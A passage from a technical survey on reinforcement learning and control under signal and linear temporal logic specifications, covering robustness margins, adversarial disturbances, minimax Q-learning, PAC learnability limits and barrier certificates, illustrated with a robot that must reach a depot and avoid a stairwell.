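- For $\mathsf{F}_{[a,b]}\varphi$, it is the largest.

Suppose the robot drives along a corridor where the depot begins at 5 metres and the stairwell just beyond 8. It must stay at or below 8 and reach 5 within ten steps:

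$$\mathsf{G}_{[0,10]}(x\le 8)\;\wedge\;\mathsf{F}_{[0,10]}(x\ge 5).$$

The robot starts at 0 and moves 0.74 metres per step, so its position peaks at 7.4 on step ten. The first part has a margin of $8-7.4=0.6$ and the second a margin of $7.4-5=2.4$. The margin of the whole formula is $\min(0.6,\,2.4)=0.6$. Any signal that stays within 0.6 metres of this one at every step also satisfies the task.

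This margin covers changes in position but not in timing. A signal that stays at 0 for nine steps and jumps to 7.4 on step ten has the same margin of 0.6. If the jump comes one step later, the robot misses the deadline and the margin falls to $-5$. To defend against a timing attack, the designer needs a separate measure of how long the signal can be delayed before the task fails.

The margin also doesn't measure how large a disturbance the robot can withstand. Suppose the position follows $x(k+1)=x(k)+u(k)$ and the adversary adds 0.1 metres, a sixth of the margin, to each command. If the robot doesn't correct for this, its position has shifted by 1.0 metre after ten steps, which puts it at 8.4, inside the stairwell.

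Feedback can prevent this. If the robot measures its position and corrects the whole error at every step, the error never exceeds 0.1, and a margin of at least 0.5 remains. If it corrects only half the error each time, the error stays below 0.2. Without correction, the same pushes would move a less stable machine farther than the robot. With $x(k+1)=1.2\,x(k)+u(k)$, they shift the state by about 2.6 after ten steps. To turn a margin into a guarantee against attacks, the designer must bound how far the allowed disturbances can move the state while the controller is running.

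Random tests can miss the problem. If each push on the uncorrected robot is $+0.1$ or $-0.1$ with equal probability, the robot enters the stairwell in only about 1 per cent of runs, whereas an adversary that always chooses $+0.1$ drives it there every time.

### Learning from the margin

When the dynamics are unknown, a learning algorithm can use the margin as a reward. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Aksaray and colleagues, 2015) compares maximising the probability of satisfaction with maximising the expected margin. If no policy can satisfy the formula, every policy has probability 0 of satisfying it, like the routes past the stairwell in the previous section, but maximising the margin still favours the policy that comes closest. The paper also reports better results from maximising the margin in two simulated navigation studies.

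A high average margin can hide frequent failures. If one route always has a margin of 0.2 and another has a margin of 2 half the time and $-1$ the other half, the second has the higher average, 0.5, but fails on half its runs. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) therefore maximises the probability of satisfaction and uses the average margin only for evaluation.

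Timed tasks also require memory. Jones and colleagues include the last $\tau$ regions in the state, where $\tau$ is the number of steps needed to check the inner formula. A floor with 400 cells and five possible moves per step has up to 781 million ten-step histories. Tracking the depot deadline with a clock that counts from 0 to 10 requires about 4,400 combinations of cell and time.

Bozkurt and colleagues use clocks to track deadlines. They translate the formula into a timed automaton that can follow several requirements at once, and keep a list of its active locations and clock values. The agent earns a reward for being in accepting locations. They prove that a policy with the maximum expected return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1.

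The proof establishes little about a policy whose expected return is below the maximum. The reward averages over the requirements in a conjunction, so a policy that always meets one of two requirements and never the other can earn about half the maximum return with zero probability of satisfying the whole task. A finite set of test runs also cannot establish that the expected return is exactly 1.

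To encourage larger margins, Bozkurt and colleagues treat the value of each basic statement as noisy. In their example, a position 0.1 inside a boundary counts as inside with probability 0.6. This noise has a fixed distribution, so it does not represent an adversary.

The experiments use five simulators, including a cart with a pole and several robot arms. One task requires the agent to return to a central region within 30 steps of visiting either of two targets, much like the depot deadline. The learned policies reach perfect or nearly perfect satisfaction rates, while methods that learn from past observations do much worse on this task. A version without the simulated noise satisfies the task about as often, but usually with smaller margins.

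### Choosing times and staying in tubes

Meng and colleagues simplify the learning problem by choosing a specific time for each goal. If a robot must reach A and B within 160 steps, their program might schedule A for step 35 and B for step 120. One neural network learns to follow such schedules, and a second estimates which schedule is most promising from the starting state.

Across ten tasks per simulator, the method succeeds in 86.5 per cent of tests on a quadrotor and 61.6 per cent on a four-legged robot, where most of the other methods stay below 10 per cent. Meng and colleagues do not guarantee that training finds the best policy, and their dynamics include no disturbance. The method also excludes "always eventually" formulas, such as the depot clause of $\varphi_{10}$.

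The schedule could be fragile under attack because the program chooses it once, at the start, and the training reward counts a visit only if the robot is in the region at the scheduled step. If an adversary delays the robot by one step, the robot can miss its scheduled visit to A even though the formula allows another 125 steps. Choosing a new schedule after each delay might help, but the tests don't include this.

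Another approach is to turn the formula into a moving region of safe positions. A spatiotemporal tube specifies a set $\Gamma(t)$ for each time $t$, chosen so that any path that stays in the tube satisfies the formula. Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, reward the agent for staying near the centre. If the tube is a ball with centre $c(t)$ and radius $r(t)$, the reward is proportional to

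$$r(t)-\lVert x(t)-c(t)\rVert.$$

They prove that staying in the tube is sufficient, which follows from the definition of the tube. They do not prove that the learned policy stays there, and they leave such guarantees to future work. Their model has no disturbance term, although they say the method handles disturbances.

Jagabathula and colleagues report that the cart in their cart-pole test briefly leaves the tube between seconds 10 and 12 but still completes the task. They present this recovery as an advantage over controllers that stop working outside the tube, but acknowledge that even a brief excursion could cause a collision.

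The reward may have contributed to the excursion. For box-shaped tubes, like the one in this test, the reward is a weighted sum of the distances to the walls in each dimension, with distances outside the tube counted as negative. With equal weights, a state that is 0.1 outside in one dimension and 0.5 inside in another still gets a positive reward. Using the smallest of these distances instead would make the reward negative whenever the state leaves the tube.

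### Tests under disturbance

*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) tests a learned controller under disturbance. The controller sets the throttle in a simplified simulation of an F-16 fighter and must keep the airspeed close to a target during the last seconds of each run. A shield predicts the airspeed for each throttle setting it considers and, if possible, chooses one that meets this requirement with a positive margin even after allowing for the expected prediction error.

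It estimates that error by conformal prediction, which measures a predictor's errors on data not used to fit it and finds a bound $q$ that covers a chosen share $1-\delta$ of them. If new data come from the same distribution, the next value lies within $q$ of the prediction with probability at least $1-\delta$, whatever the form of that distribution.

Beirami and Islam compare this shield with a simpler one that only limits how fast the throttle can change. The harder scenarios add disturbances such as noise, delays and a different aerodynamic model, and narrow the permitted error in airspeed. The table shows the percentage of 20 runs that satisfy the formula.

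| Scenario | No shield | Simple shield | Conformal shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mild stress | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Moderate stress | 90 | 95 | 100 |
| Strong stress | 60 | 75 | 95 |

Under strong stress, the conformal shield succeeds in 19 runs, compared with 15 for the simple shield and 12 without a shield. Its improvement over no shield is unlikely to be due to chance, but its four-run lead over the simple shield could be.

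Beirami and Islam's settings do not support their description of the result as a strong probabilistic guarantee. They use $\delta=0.30$, so the bound covers only 70 per cent of one-step errors, and the shield uses predictions six steps ahead. If the errors were independent, all six would stay within the bound with probability about 0.12. They also calibrate the predictor under nominal conditions, but the stress tests change the aircraft's behaviour. Enlarging the bound can restore the coverage if the designer knows how far the distribution may shift, but an adversary need not stay within that limit.

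The study's stresses are scripted, so it measures performance under difficult conditions but not against an opponent that looks for the controller's weaknesses. Falsification searches for such weaknesses by looking for the permitted disturbance that minimizes the margin. For the uncorrected robot in the corridor, that is a push of $+0.1$ at every step, which lowers the margin from 0.6 to $-0.4$. In adversarial training, the controller would then train against the disturbances found this way.

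*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) describes an earlier STL learning method that models the agents as players in a finite stochastic game and uses deep Q-learning to find policies that maximise the expected margin against the best responses of adversarial agents. This objective is closer to the max-min problem than a test with random noise, but it still concerns the average margin, which can be positive even when the task often fails. If the opponent's responses also come from learning or search, they may miss the worst attack, in which case the controller's measured margin will be too high.

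## Can the controller be learned when the model is unknown?

When the transition probabilities are unknown, the designer cannot run value iteration on the product game, but a learning algorithm can still improve a controller by playing the game repeatedly. If the rewards encode the LTL formula correctly and the two sides take turns, the learned controller converges to an optimal one. In general, however, no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal controller after a fixed number of steps, and a controller that beats its training opponent may still lose to a stronger opponent.

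### Rewards that ignore frequency

Giving the robot one point per depot visit rewarded frequent visits, so it preferred the risky shortcut. Bozkurt and colleagues (2020) avoid this by using two discount factors. In an accepting state, such as *just visited*, the agent receives a reward of $1-\gamma_B$ and discounts all later rewards by $\gamma_B$. In any other state, it receives no reward and discounts by $\gamma$, which is closer to 1.

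We can interpret a discount factor as the probability that the run continues. Each depot visit then ends the run in a win with probability $1-\gamma_B$, every other step ends it in a loss with probability $1-\gamma$, and the expected return is the probability of winning. If $1-\gamma$ is much smaller than $1-\gamma_B$, a robot that keeps returning to the depot will almost certainly win before it loses, even if its visits are far apart.

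For a loop that visits the depot every ten steps, the value at the moment of a visit satisfies

$$V=(1-\gamma_B)+\gamma_B\,\gamma^{9}\,V,\qquad\text{so}\qquad V=\frac{1-\gamma_B}{1-\gamma_B\,\gamma^{9}}.$$

The safe loop satisfies the task with probability 1, but its value is about 0.92 with $\gamma_B=0.99$ and $\gamma=0.9999$, and only about 0.10 with both set to 0.99. The shortcut succeeds half the time and has a value of about 0.5 under either setting. The learner therefore chooses the safe loop with the first pair of discounts and the shortcut with the second.

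Longer loops need a $\gamma$ even closer to 1. With $\gamma_B = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 0.9999$, a loop of 1,000 steps gives a return of only about 0.10. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that for any fixed pair of deterministic stationary policies, the expected return approaches the satisfaction probability as both discounts approach 1, provided that $(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma_B)$ approaches 0.

A state that the Rabin pair allows only finitely often gives no reward and has the strongest discount, $\gamma_C$. The 2020 experiments use 0.99 for $\gamma_C$, 0.9999 for $\gamma_B$ and 0.999999 for $\gamma$. With these settings, a ten-step loop that contains one state of this kind and one accepting state has a value of about 0.01, close to the correct value of 0.

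### Why the automaton must not guess

Many learning methods for MDPs use limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which have a simple acceptance condition but leave some choices open. For $\mathsf{FG}\,\mathit{depot}$, such an automaton has to guess the moment after which the robot will stay in the depot forever. If the robot leaves after the guess, the automaton rejects the run. The learner treats the guess as an extra action, which works in an MDP because there is no adversary to react to it.

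Suppose the robot is at the depot and an adversary can push it out once, after which the robot can return and stay for good. The robot satisfies $\mathsf{FG}\,\mathit{depot}$ whatever the adversary does. But in the product game, the adversary can wait for the guess and then push. If the robot delays its guess until after the push, the adversary never pushes, so the robot never guesses. The product game therefore has value 0, although the true worst-case probability is 1. A real attacker couldn't see the guess, because it exists only in the controller's memory.

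In a deterministic parity automaton, the current state and label determine the next state, so no guessing is needed. Every transition has a number, called a colour, and the automaton accepts a run if the largest colour that occurs infinitely often is odd. For $\mathsf{FG}\,\mathit{depot}$, a step at the depot can have colour 1 and any other step colour 2. The single push produces a few 2s and then 1s forever, so the automaton accepts the run. Every LTL formula has an equivalent deterministic parity automaton.

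### Minimax Q-learning

Bozkurt and colleagues combine the unknown game with the automaton and learn a number $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each product state $s$. This number estimates the return after taking $a$ if both sides then play optimally. After each move from $s$ to $s'$, the algorithm updates it with a learning rate $\alpha$:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[R(s)+\Gamma(s)\,V(s')\Big].$$

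Here $R$ and $\Gamma$ are the reward and discount of the current state, and $V(s')$ is the largest $Q$-value at $s'$ if the controller chooses the action there and the smallest if the adversary does.

Suppose the estimate for "north" is 0.5 and the move leads to a state where the adversary has two actions, worth 0.8 and 0.3. With $\alpha=0.1$, no reward and a discount close to 1, the new estimate is $0.9\times0.5+0.1\times0.3=0.48$. The algorithm is model-free, so it only has to observe where each move leads.

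The estimates converge if the learning rate falls at a suitable pace and both the controller and the adversary try every action in every state infinitely often. These include actions that send the robot into the stairwell, so the method offers no safety during training. The program chooses moves for both, some at random, to ensure enough exploration.

Even if the estimates converge, the learned policy may be wrong if the rewards rank policies incorrectly. A finite turn-based product game has finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so their satisfaction probabilities are either equal or differ by at least some fixed amount. Once the discounts are close enough to 1, the policy with the best worst-case return also has the best worst-case satisfaction probability. How close they need to be depends on the unknown game, so a designer can't tell whether the chosen values are close enough.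 The argument also doesn't extend to simultaneous moves, where the controller may need to randomise and has infinitely many mixtures to choose from.

### Tasks with several ways to succeed

When a formula's Rabin automaton has several pairs, the 2020 method makes a copy of the game for each pair. The controller can switch between copies only finitely often, so it must eventually commit to one pair. This gives a lower bound on the satisfaction probability, and the bound can be far below the actual probability.

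In one example from the paper, the adversary repeatedly sends the run to state 1 or state 2. One pair requires infinitely many visits to state 1, and the other requires infinitely many visits to state 2 and only finitely many to state 1. Every run satisfies one of the pairs, so the true probability is 1. But the lower bound is 0, because an adversary that sees the controller commit to one pair can always choose the state that makes that pair fail.

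The 2021 paper by Bozkurt and colleagues removes this problem with parity automata. If there are $\kappa$ colours, numbered from 0, a state of colour $c$ has

$$R=\begin{cases}\varepsilon^{\kappa-c}&\text{if } c \text{ is odd}\\0&\text{if } c \text{ is even}\end{cases}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Gamma=1-\varepsilon^{\kappa-c}.$$

Larger colours are discounted more strongly, so the largest recurring colour determines the return. With two colours and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the discount factors are 0.99 and 0.9999, as in the ten-step loop. As $\varepsilon$ approaches 0, the expected return approaches the satisfaction probability for every LTL formula.

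Learning slows as the number of colours grows. With seven colours and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the discount for colour 0 is $1-10^{-14}$, so a reward takes an enormous number of steps to lose its influence. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore start the run at a level that treats all large colours as one. Whenever the run meets a colour too large for its current level, it moves with a small probability to a level that distinguishes that colour. A run that keeps meeting large colours eventually moves up, while one that meets them only a few times can stay at a lower level, where learning is faster.

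A simpler variant lets the controller choose one odd colour to pursue and uses only three discounts. Like the Rabin copies, it can fail because the adversary can see the choice and respond to it.

### Grid and robot-arm results

The 2020 paper tests its method on a floor of 25 cells. The robot must visit cells $b$ and $c$ infinitely often and eventually remain within one of two safe areas:

$$\mathsf{GF}\,b\wedge\mathsf{GF}\,c\wedge(\mathsf{FG}\,d\vee\mathsf{FG}\,e).$$

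The adversary sees each command and can choose one or both sideways directions. The robot then drifts in each chosen direction with probability 0.1. After 128,000 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, the learned controller moves the robot between $b$ and $c$ along a route where the adversary cannot force it out of the safe area.

In a second study, an adversarial agent chases the robot, giving 625 combinations of positions, and the formula also requires that the two never meet. After 512,000 episodes, the robot has learned to stay where it is unless the pursuer is in the same zone. Moving between the top and bottom of the floor traps an agent with probability at least 0.2, and by staying put the robot leaves that risk to the pursuer. In both studies, Bozkurt and colleagues report the learner's own estimates of success and do not compare the method with another.

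The 2021 tests are stronger. They use three floors and the formula

$$\big((\mathsf{FG}\,w\wedge\mathsf{GF}\,c\wedge\mathsf{GF}\,r)\vee\mathsf{FG}\,c\big)\wedge\mathsf{G}\,\neg d.$$

The robot must never enter the danger zone $d$. It must also either eventually stay in the workspace $w$ while repeatedly visiting a charger $c$ and a region $r$, or settle at a charger. The automaton has four states and five colours. Bozkurt and colleagues evaluated the learned controllers with the model checker PRISM, which used the true probabilities to compute how well each would do against its worst adversary.

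They also ran a method from Hahn, Perez and colleagues' *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Parity Games* (2020). It uses parity automata too, but adds final states that the run enters with probabilities that depend on the colour. The task then becomes reaching a winning final state.

| What the robot must learn | All colours from the start | Colours added when needed | One chosen colour | Hahn and colleagues |
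|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle at a charger outside the workspace | learns well | about as well | about as well | poor |
| Settle at a charger inside the workspace | needs 100 million steps | much faster | fastest | fails within a billion steps |
| Keep visiting a charger and a region | slow | fastest | fails | fails |

If the ending probabilities match the discounts, the two approaches have the same expected return. Hahn and colleagues' learner gets a reward only when a run ends in a win, whereas Bozkurt and colleagues' learner gets a small reward for every accepting step. On the second floor, the chance of a winning end was $10^{-8}$ per step, so a robot that sat at the charger for a billion steps would get about ten wins. A larger $\varepsilon$ would produce more wins but lose some accuracy. The comparison comes from the competing method's designers, but their explanation fits the arithmetic.

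The last study uses a simulated robot arm with seven joints. The arm must touch a green ball and a blue ball repeatedly, eventually stay within a box around them, and never touch a red ball. Neural networks replace the table of $Q$-values, so the convergence theorem no longer applies. The learned controller was nearly optimal after about 1.4 million steps, as measured by how often it reached both targets at least five times in the last 100 steps of an episode without touching the red ball. This measure ignores whether the arm stays in the box. The adversary is also weak, since it acts only once, choosing one of five random positions for the red ball before the arm moves.

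### How many steps are enough?

With a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, the designer would know when to stop training. The designer chooses an error $\epsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the algorithm must return a policy within $\epsilon$ of the optimum after a number of steps that depends only on $\epsilon$, $\delta$, and the numbers of states and actions.

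*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that PAC learning is impossible for most LTL formulas, even without an adversary. A formula is PAC-learnable if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it is true. "Reach the depot within ten steps" meets this condition, but neither half of the depot-and-stairwell task does.

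Their argument uses two environments that look the same for a long time. In each, a robot stands before two buttons. With probability $p$ per press, one lets it into the depot and the other drops it into the stairwell. Otherwise nothing happens. Pressing the correct button forever succeeds with probability 1, and pressing the wrong one with probability 0. If $p=10^{-8}$, a robot that presses a million times has only a 1 per cent chance of seeing anything happen. More presses would help, but for any number fixed in advance, a small enough $p$ makes the chance just as low.

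With ordinary discounted rewards, the same ignorance matters little because events far in the future hardly count. In an LTL task, the distant future counts fully, so a tiny probability can determine the outcome.

This doesn't contradict the convergence results of Bozkurt and colleagues, which concern the limit of infinitely many steps and sufficiently weak discounts. With $\gamma=0.9999$, the correct button has a value of only about 0.0001 to the learner, even though it always works eventually. A third option that immediately gets the robot into the depot with probability 0.5, and into the stairwell otherwise, would have a value 5,000 times higher. Yang and colleagues therefore say that rewards that match LTL only in the limit change the problem, and they call the limit unreachable.

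Learning is harder still when an adversary hinders exploration during training. Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis (2026), in *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives*, describe a game in which the adversary moves first and can send the learner straight to its target. If it does so throughout training, the learner never sees the rest of the game and is unprepared when the adversary later tries to keep it from the target. Similarly, an attacker could leave the depot door open until the robot goes into service. PAC methods for games therefore assume that both sides explore together, and only the resulting policy has to withstand a hostile opponent.

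### Guarantees with extra knowledge

Wen and Topcu give a PAC guarantee for games in *Probably Approximately Correct Learning in Adversarial Environments with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021). According to Bozkurt and colleagues, the approach requires the designer to know in advance which transitions are possible, though not their probabilities. It also requires that a deterministic Büchi automaton can express the formula and that some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1 against every adversary.

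These assumptions allow the algorithm to solve the LTL part before learning begins. In a finite turn-based game, the graph of possible transitions determines the states from which the controller can satisfy the specification with probability 1. The algorithm stays within those states and learns to maximize discounted reward there, so "approximately" in the guarantee refers to the reward. If every route to the depot carries a 10 per cent risk of failure, the method does not apply, even though a policy with a 0.9 chance of success would be useful.

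Knowing the smallest non-zero transition probability also helps. If every possible transition has probability at least 0.01, a robot that has tried an action 688 times without seeing a particular outcome can rule out that outcome with 99.9 per cent confidence. With a minimum of one in a million, it needs about 6.9 million trials. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) use a lower bound on this probability to calculate an interval for the value of a game. The interval narrows as learning proceeds, but Asadi and colleagues note that the method has no bound on the number of samples needed.

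Asadi and colleagues obtain such a bound by assuming that the designer knows roughly how long successful runs take, a quantity they call the expected conditional distance. If successful runs under some policy take 50 steps on average, at most 1 per cent of them take longer than 5,000. The learner can then impose a 5,000-step deadline and lose at most 0.01 in success probability. Extending this idea to games requires care because, as the paper shows, several natural definitions fail.

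When the task has a deadline, the algorithm can work backwards from the last step, testing the actions in each state until it is confident that one is nearly best. It treats unexplored states as temporary targets so that both sides help to reach them. The number of samples grows polynomially with the numbers of states and actions, the expected distance, $1/\epsilon$ and $1/\delta$. Earlier PAC methods for games ran one shared algorithm with all information public, whereas here each side runs its own algorithm and sees only the states in which it moves. Both sides must still follow the prescribed procedure.

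| What the designer must know | Tasks covered | Adversary? |
|---|---|---|
| The transition graph, and that some policy wins with probability 1 (Wen and Topcu) | those with a deterministic Büchi automaton | yes |
| The smallest non-zero probability, or the transition graph (Ashok and colleagues) | reaching a target | yes |
| The expected conditional distance (Asadi and colleagues) | reaching a target | yes |
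| The mixing time, roughly how long the system takes to settle into its long-run behaviour (*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023)) | all omega-regular tasks | no |

None of these results covers the depot task against an adversary when the controller cannot win with probability 1.

A designer can also change the task. Adding a fixed final deadline makes any formula learnable in Yang and colleagues' sense, but the formula then places no constraint on what happens afterwards. Discounted versions of LTL give later events less weight. Suppose the stairwell rule lapses with probability 0.001 at each step, and the robot has a one-in-a-million chance per step of falling in. The robot then breaks the rule with probability of about 0.001, whereas under ordinary LTL the rule never lapses and the robot is certain to break it eventually. A small error in the estimated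 risk no longer changes the answer much. This makes sense for a robot with a service life of a few thousand steps, but longer protection requires a lower lapse probability and more data.

### Gradients from a simulator

Rewards based on automata are sparse, so a learner may take millions of steps before receiving one. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) addresses this with a simulator that can calculate how a small change in an action would change later states. This helps only if the reward also changes smoothly.

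Soft labels replace true-or-false labels with probabilities. If a proposition holds when a signal $g(s)$ is positive, its soft label is $1/(1+e^{-g(s)})$, which is 0.5 at the threshold. The automaton's state becomes a list of probabilities, and the agent's reward is $(1-\gamma_B)$ times the probability that the automaton is in an accepting state.

In their parking example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second must stop between 10 and 20 metres ahead without entering the grass beyond. Any constant deceleration between 2.5 and 5 metres per second squared works. The ordinary return jumps at the edges of this range and is nearly flat elsewhere, so a learner that estimates the return's slope from noisy trials can update the controller in the wrong direction. The soft return rises smoothly, and the simulator calculates its slope with much less noise.

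The experiments use a cart with a pole and three legged robots, the largest described by 37 numbers. On the cart, two algorithms that use the simulator's gradients reach returns above 0.8 within 20 million steps. Even after 100 million steps, one of the two standard algorithms fails in all five runs, and the other fails in one. With ordinary rewards instead of soft ones, the gradient-based algorithms mostly do worse than the standard ones, which suggests that the soft rewards account for the improvement.

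However, the paper's bound on the difference between soft and ordinary returns does not hold in general. Suppose the task is to visit the depot or the charger infinitely often, and the robot never visits either. If the soft labels give each place a probability of 0.01 at every step, the soft return is about 0.67 with the discounts 0.99 and 0.9999, because rare false visits add up over an endless run. The ordinary return is 0, but the bound allows a difference of at most 0.01. The paper does acknowledge that the LTL result is correct only if labels away from the threshold are exactly 0 or 1.

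The method handles only MDPs, which have no adversary. Applying it to a game would require adding an opponent and replacing its limit-deterministic automaton with a different kind. Its gradients come from a simulator of the machine's physics, so the designer needs a fairly good model from the start.

### Beating a trained opponent

In adversarial training, the controller and an opponent learn by playing against each other. Let $\mu$ be the resulting controller and $\hat\tau$ the opponent it trained against. Then

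$$\min_{\tau}\,Pr^{\mu\tau}(\varphi)\;\le\;Pr^{\mu\hat\tau}(\varphi).$$

The success rate against $\hat\tau$ is therefore an upper limit on what the controller guarantees, and the true guarantee may be much lower.

In the two-route game, suppose the opponent has learned to jam the left route every time. The robot then learns to go right, where it succeeds with probability 0.7. If the opponent learns to jam the right route instead, this probability falls to 0.1, so the robot switches to the left route and the opponent goes back to jamming that one. Training can repeat this cycle without the robot learning to choose each route with equal probability, which would guarantee a success probability of 0.5.

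An opponent may also lack the memory it needs. In an example from the 2021 paper by Bozkurt and colleagues, a robot satisfies its task if it eventually works without interruption while charging again and again, or eventually charges without interruption. At the charger, the adversary can switch the robot off, which stops the work, or move it to the workspace, which stops the charging. The robot succeeds if the adversary always takes the same action, but fails if the adversary alternates. An opponent that learns one fixed action per location would never learn to alternate, so the robot would pass every test even though its worst-case probability of satisfying the task is 0. Bozkurt and colleagues let the adversary's action also depend on the automaton state, which gives it the memory to alternate.

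Even an opponent with enough memory has to find the attack. If only one sequence of ten moves works and there are four moves to choose from at each step, an opponent exploring at random finds it about once in a million attempts. Until the opponent finds it, the controller looks as safe as one without this weakness.

The designer can certify the controller by fixing its policy and searching for the strongest attack on it. Only the adversary then makes choices, so the game becomes an MDP that a model checker can solve exactly. PRISM did this for the 2021 grids because the experimenters knew the transition probabilities. When the model is unknown, finding the strongest attack is itself an infinite-horizon learning problem, and that attack may depend on a transition too rare to have appeared in any test.

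## How does a barrier certificate bound the chance of failure?

When the designer has an equation for the robot, a barrier certificate can bound the probability of failure without dividing the floor into cells. A barrier certificate is a function $B$ that gives every physical state a non-negative number, low where the robot starts and high where it must not go. If no step can raise $B$ by much on average, the robot is unlikely to reach the high states in a short time.

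Lavaei and colleagues present certificates as a way to avoid grids, which grow exponentially with the number of state variables. With 20 intervals per variable, a grid for a robot with six state variables has 64 million cells, while a polynomial of degree four in those variables has only 210 coefficients. A certificate proves an upper bound on the robot's chance of failure, but failing to find a certificate doesn't show that the robot is unsafe.

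### The bound

Let $X_0$ be the set of start states and $X_1$ the set of unsafe states. Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani (2018), in *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, require constants $\delta$ and $c$ such that

$$B(x)\le\delta \;\text{ on } X_0,\qquad B(x)\ge 1 \;\text{ on } X_1,\qquad \mathbb E\big[B(x(k+1))\mid x(k)=x\big]\le B(x)+c \;\text{ for all } x.$$

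The probability of reaching $X_1$ within $N$ steps is then at most $\delta+cN$.

The proof adds to $B$ an allowance for the growth still to come:

$$M_k=B(x(k))+c\,(N-k).$$

Each step raises $B$ by at most $c$ on average and lowers the allowance by $c$, so the expected value of $M$ never increases, which makes $M$ a supermartingale. Suppose we stop the process when $B$ first reaches 1, or at step $N$ if it hasn't by then. The expected value of $M$ when we stop is at most its starting value, which is at most $\delta+cN$. If the robot enters the stairwell with probability $p$, then $M$ is at least 1 when we stop with probability at least $p$. Since $M$ is never negative, its expected value is at least $p$. Therefore $p\le\delta+cN$.

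Because the process stops when $B$ reaches 1, the growth condition only has to hold at states where $B$ is below 1.

With $c=0$, the bound does not depend on $N$, so it holds for unlimited time. Earlier work on stochastic systems required $c=0$, but Jagtap and colleagues point out that this assumes a stable system whose noise vanishes at its equilibrium. A robot on a slippery floor has noise in every state. Allowing $c>0$ lets the method handle such systems, but the bound then gets looser with every step.

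### Adding the adversary

Ramasubramanian and colleagues extend the growth condition to a machine under attack. In a secure control barrier certificate, the next state depends on the controller's command $u$, the attack $a$ and the noise $w$, and every state $x$ must satisfy

$$\inf_{u}\,\sup_{a}\;\mathbb E_w\big[B(f(x,u,a,w))\big]\le B(x)+c.$$

So in each state, at least one command keeps the barrier's expected growth to at most $c$ under every attack, even if the adversary sees the command first. The bound $\delta+cN$ follows as before.

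The theorem covers stationary adversaries, but the proof works for any adversary that chooses its attack before the noise occurs. The condition limits the growth at each state separately, so an adversary gains nothing by remembering the past or choosing its attacks at random.

The same paper gives an exact method that works backwards from the last step, like value iteration, but on a continuous floor it needs a grid again.

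Certificates can also protect a machine that already has a controller. Lin, Chong and colleagues (2026) start from a controller designed for stability and use certificates to keep the state within a safe set under actuator and sensor attacks (*Secondary safety control for systems with sector bounded nonlinearities*).

### A robot on a landing

Suppose the robot waits on a landing with stairs one metre away on either side. Its distance $x$ from the middle, in metres, follows

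$$x(k+1)=0.5\,x(k)+u(k)+0.1\,a(k)+w(k),$$

where the attack $a$ lies between $-1$ and $1$ and the noise $w$ is uniform between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. The robot starts within 0.1 metres of the middle and must not reach $|x|\ge1$ within ten steps. The controller chooses $u=-0.5x$, which cancels the first term and leaves $x(k+1)=0.1a+w$.

Try $B=x^2$. On the start states it is at most 0.01, so $\delta=0.01$, and on the stairs it is at least 1. The expected next value is

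$$\mathbb E\big[(0.1a+w)^2\big]=0.01a^2+\tfrac{0.01}{3}\le 0.0133.$$

The growth is largest at $x=0$, where $B$ is 0, so $c=0.0133$. The probability of failure within ten steps is at most $0.01+10\times0.0133=0.143$, so the probability of staying safe is at least 0.857. Without the adversary, $c$ would be 0.0033 and the guaranteed probability of safety would be 0.957.

The true probability is 1. After the first step the robot is never more than 0.2 metres from the middle, because the attack and the noise can each move it by at most 0.1 metres. Other choices of $B$ give bounds closer to 1.

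| Certificate $B$ | $\delta$ | $c$ | Guaranteed safety for ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x^2$ | 0.01 | 0.0133 | 0.857 |
| $x^4$ | 0.0001 | 0.00032 | 0.997 |
| $x^8$ | $10^{-8}$ | $2.8\times10^{-7}$ | 0.999997 |
| 0 up to $\lvert x\rvert=0.2$, then rising in a straight line to 1 at $\lvert x\rvert=1$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Higher powers give tighter bounds because they are flatter near the middle, where the robot spends its time, and steeper near the stairs. The last certificate is exact and holds for unlimited time, but it is not a polynomial because it has a corner at 0.2.

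If noise spreads the robot's next position over an interval, then at the lowest point of a nonconstant polynomial $B$, the expected next value is strictly higher than the current one. Every polynomial certificate for this robot therefore has $c>0$, and its guarantee eventually runs out, after 74 steps for $x^2$ and 3,124 for $x^4$.

The bounds are also a poor way to compare controllers. If the controller does nothing, the robot still never gets more than 0.4 metres from the middle, so it is just as safe. But the safety probability guaranteed by $x^2$ falls from 0.857 to 0.823, because the certificate gives a looser bound for this controller.

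If the adversary saw the noise before acting, the original guarantee for $x^2$ would no longer hold, because it could always push in the direction of the slip. The expected next value would then rise to 0.0233, and the guarantee would fall to 0.757.

### Finding the function

A few lines of algebra are enough for the landing, but for a machine with several variables, a program has to search for $B$, which is difficult because it must check an inequality at infinitely many states. Sum-of-squares optimisation does this for polynomials. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares of other polynomials, such as $2x^2-2x+1=x^2+(x-1)^2$, is never negative. To find these squares, a solver writes the polynomial as $z^{\mathsf T}Qz$, where $z$ lists powers and products of the variables, and looks for a matrix $Q$ with no negative eigenvalues. This is a semidefinite program, a convex problem for which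 efficient solvers exist.

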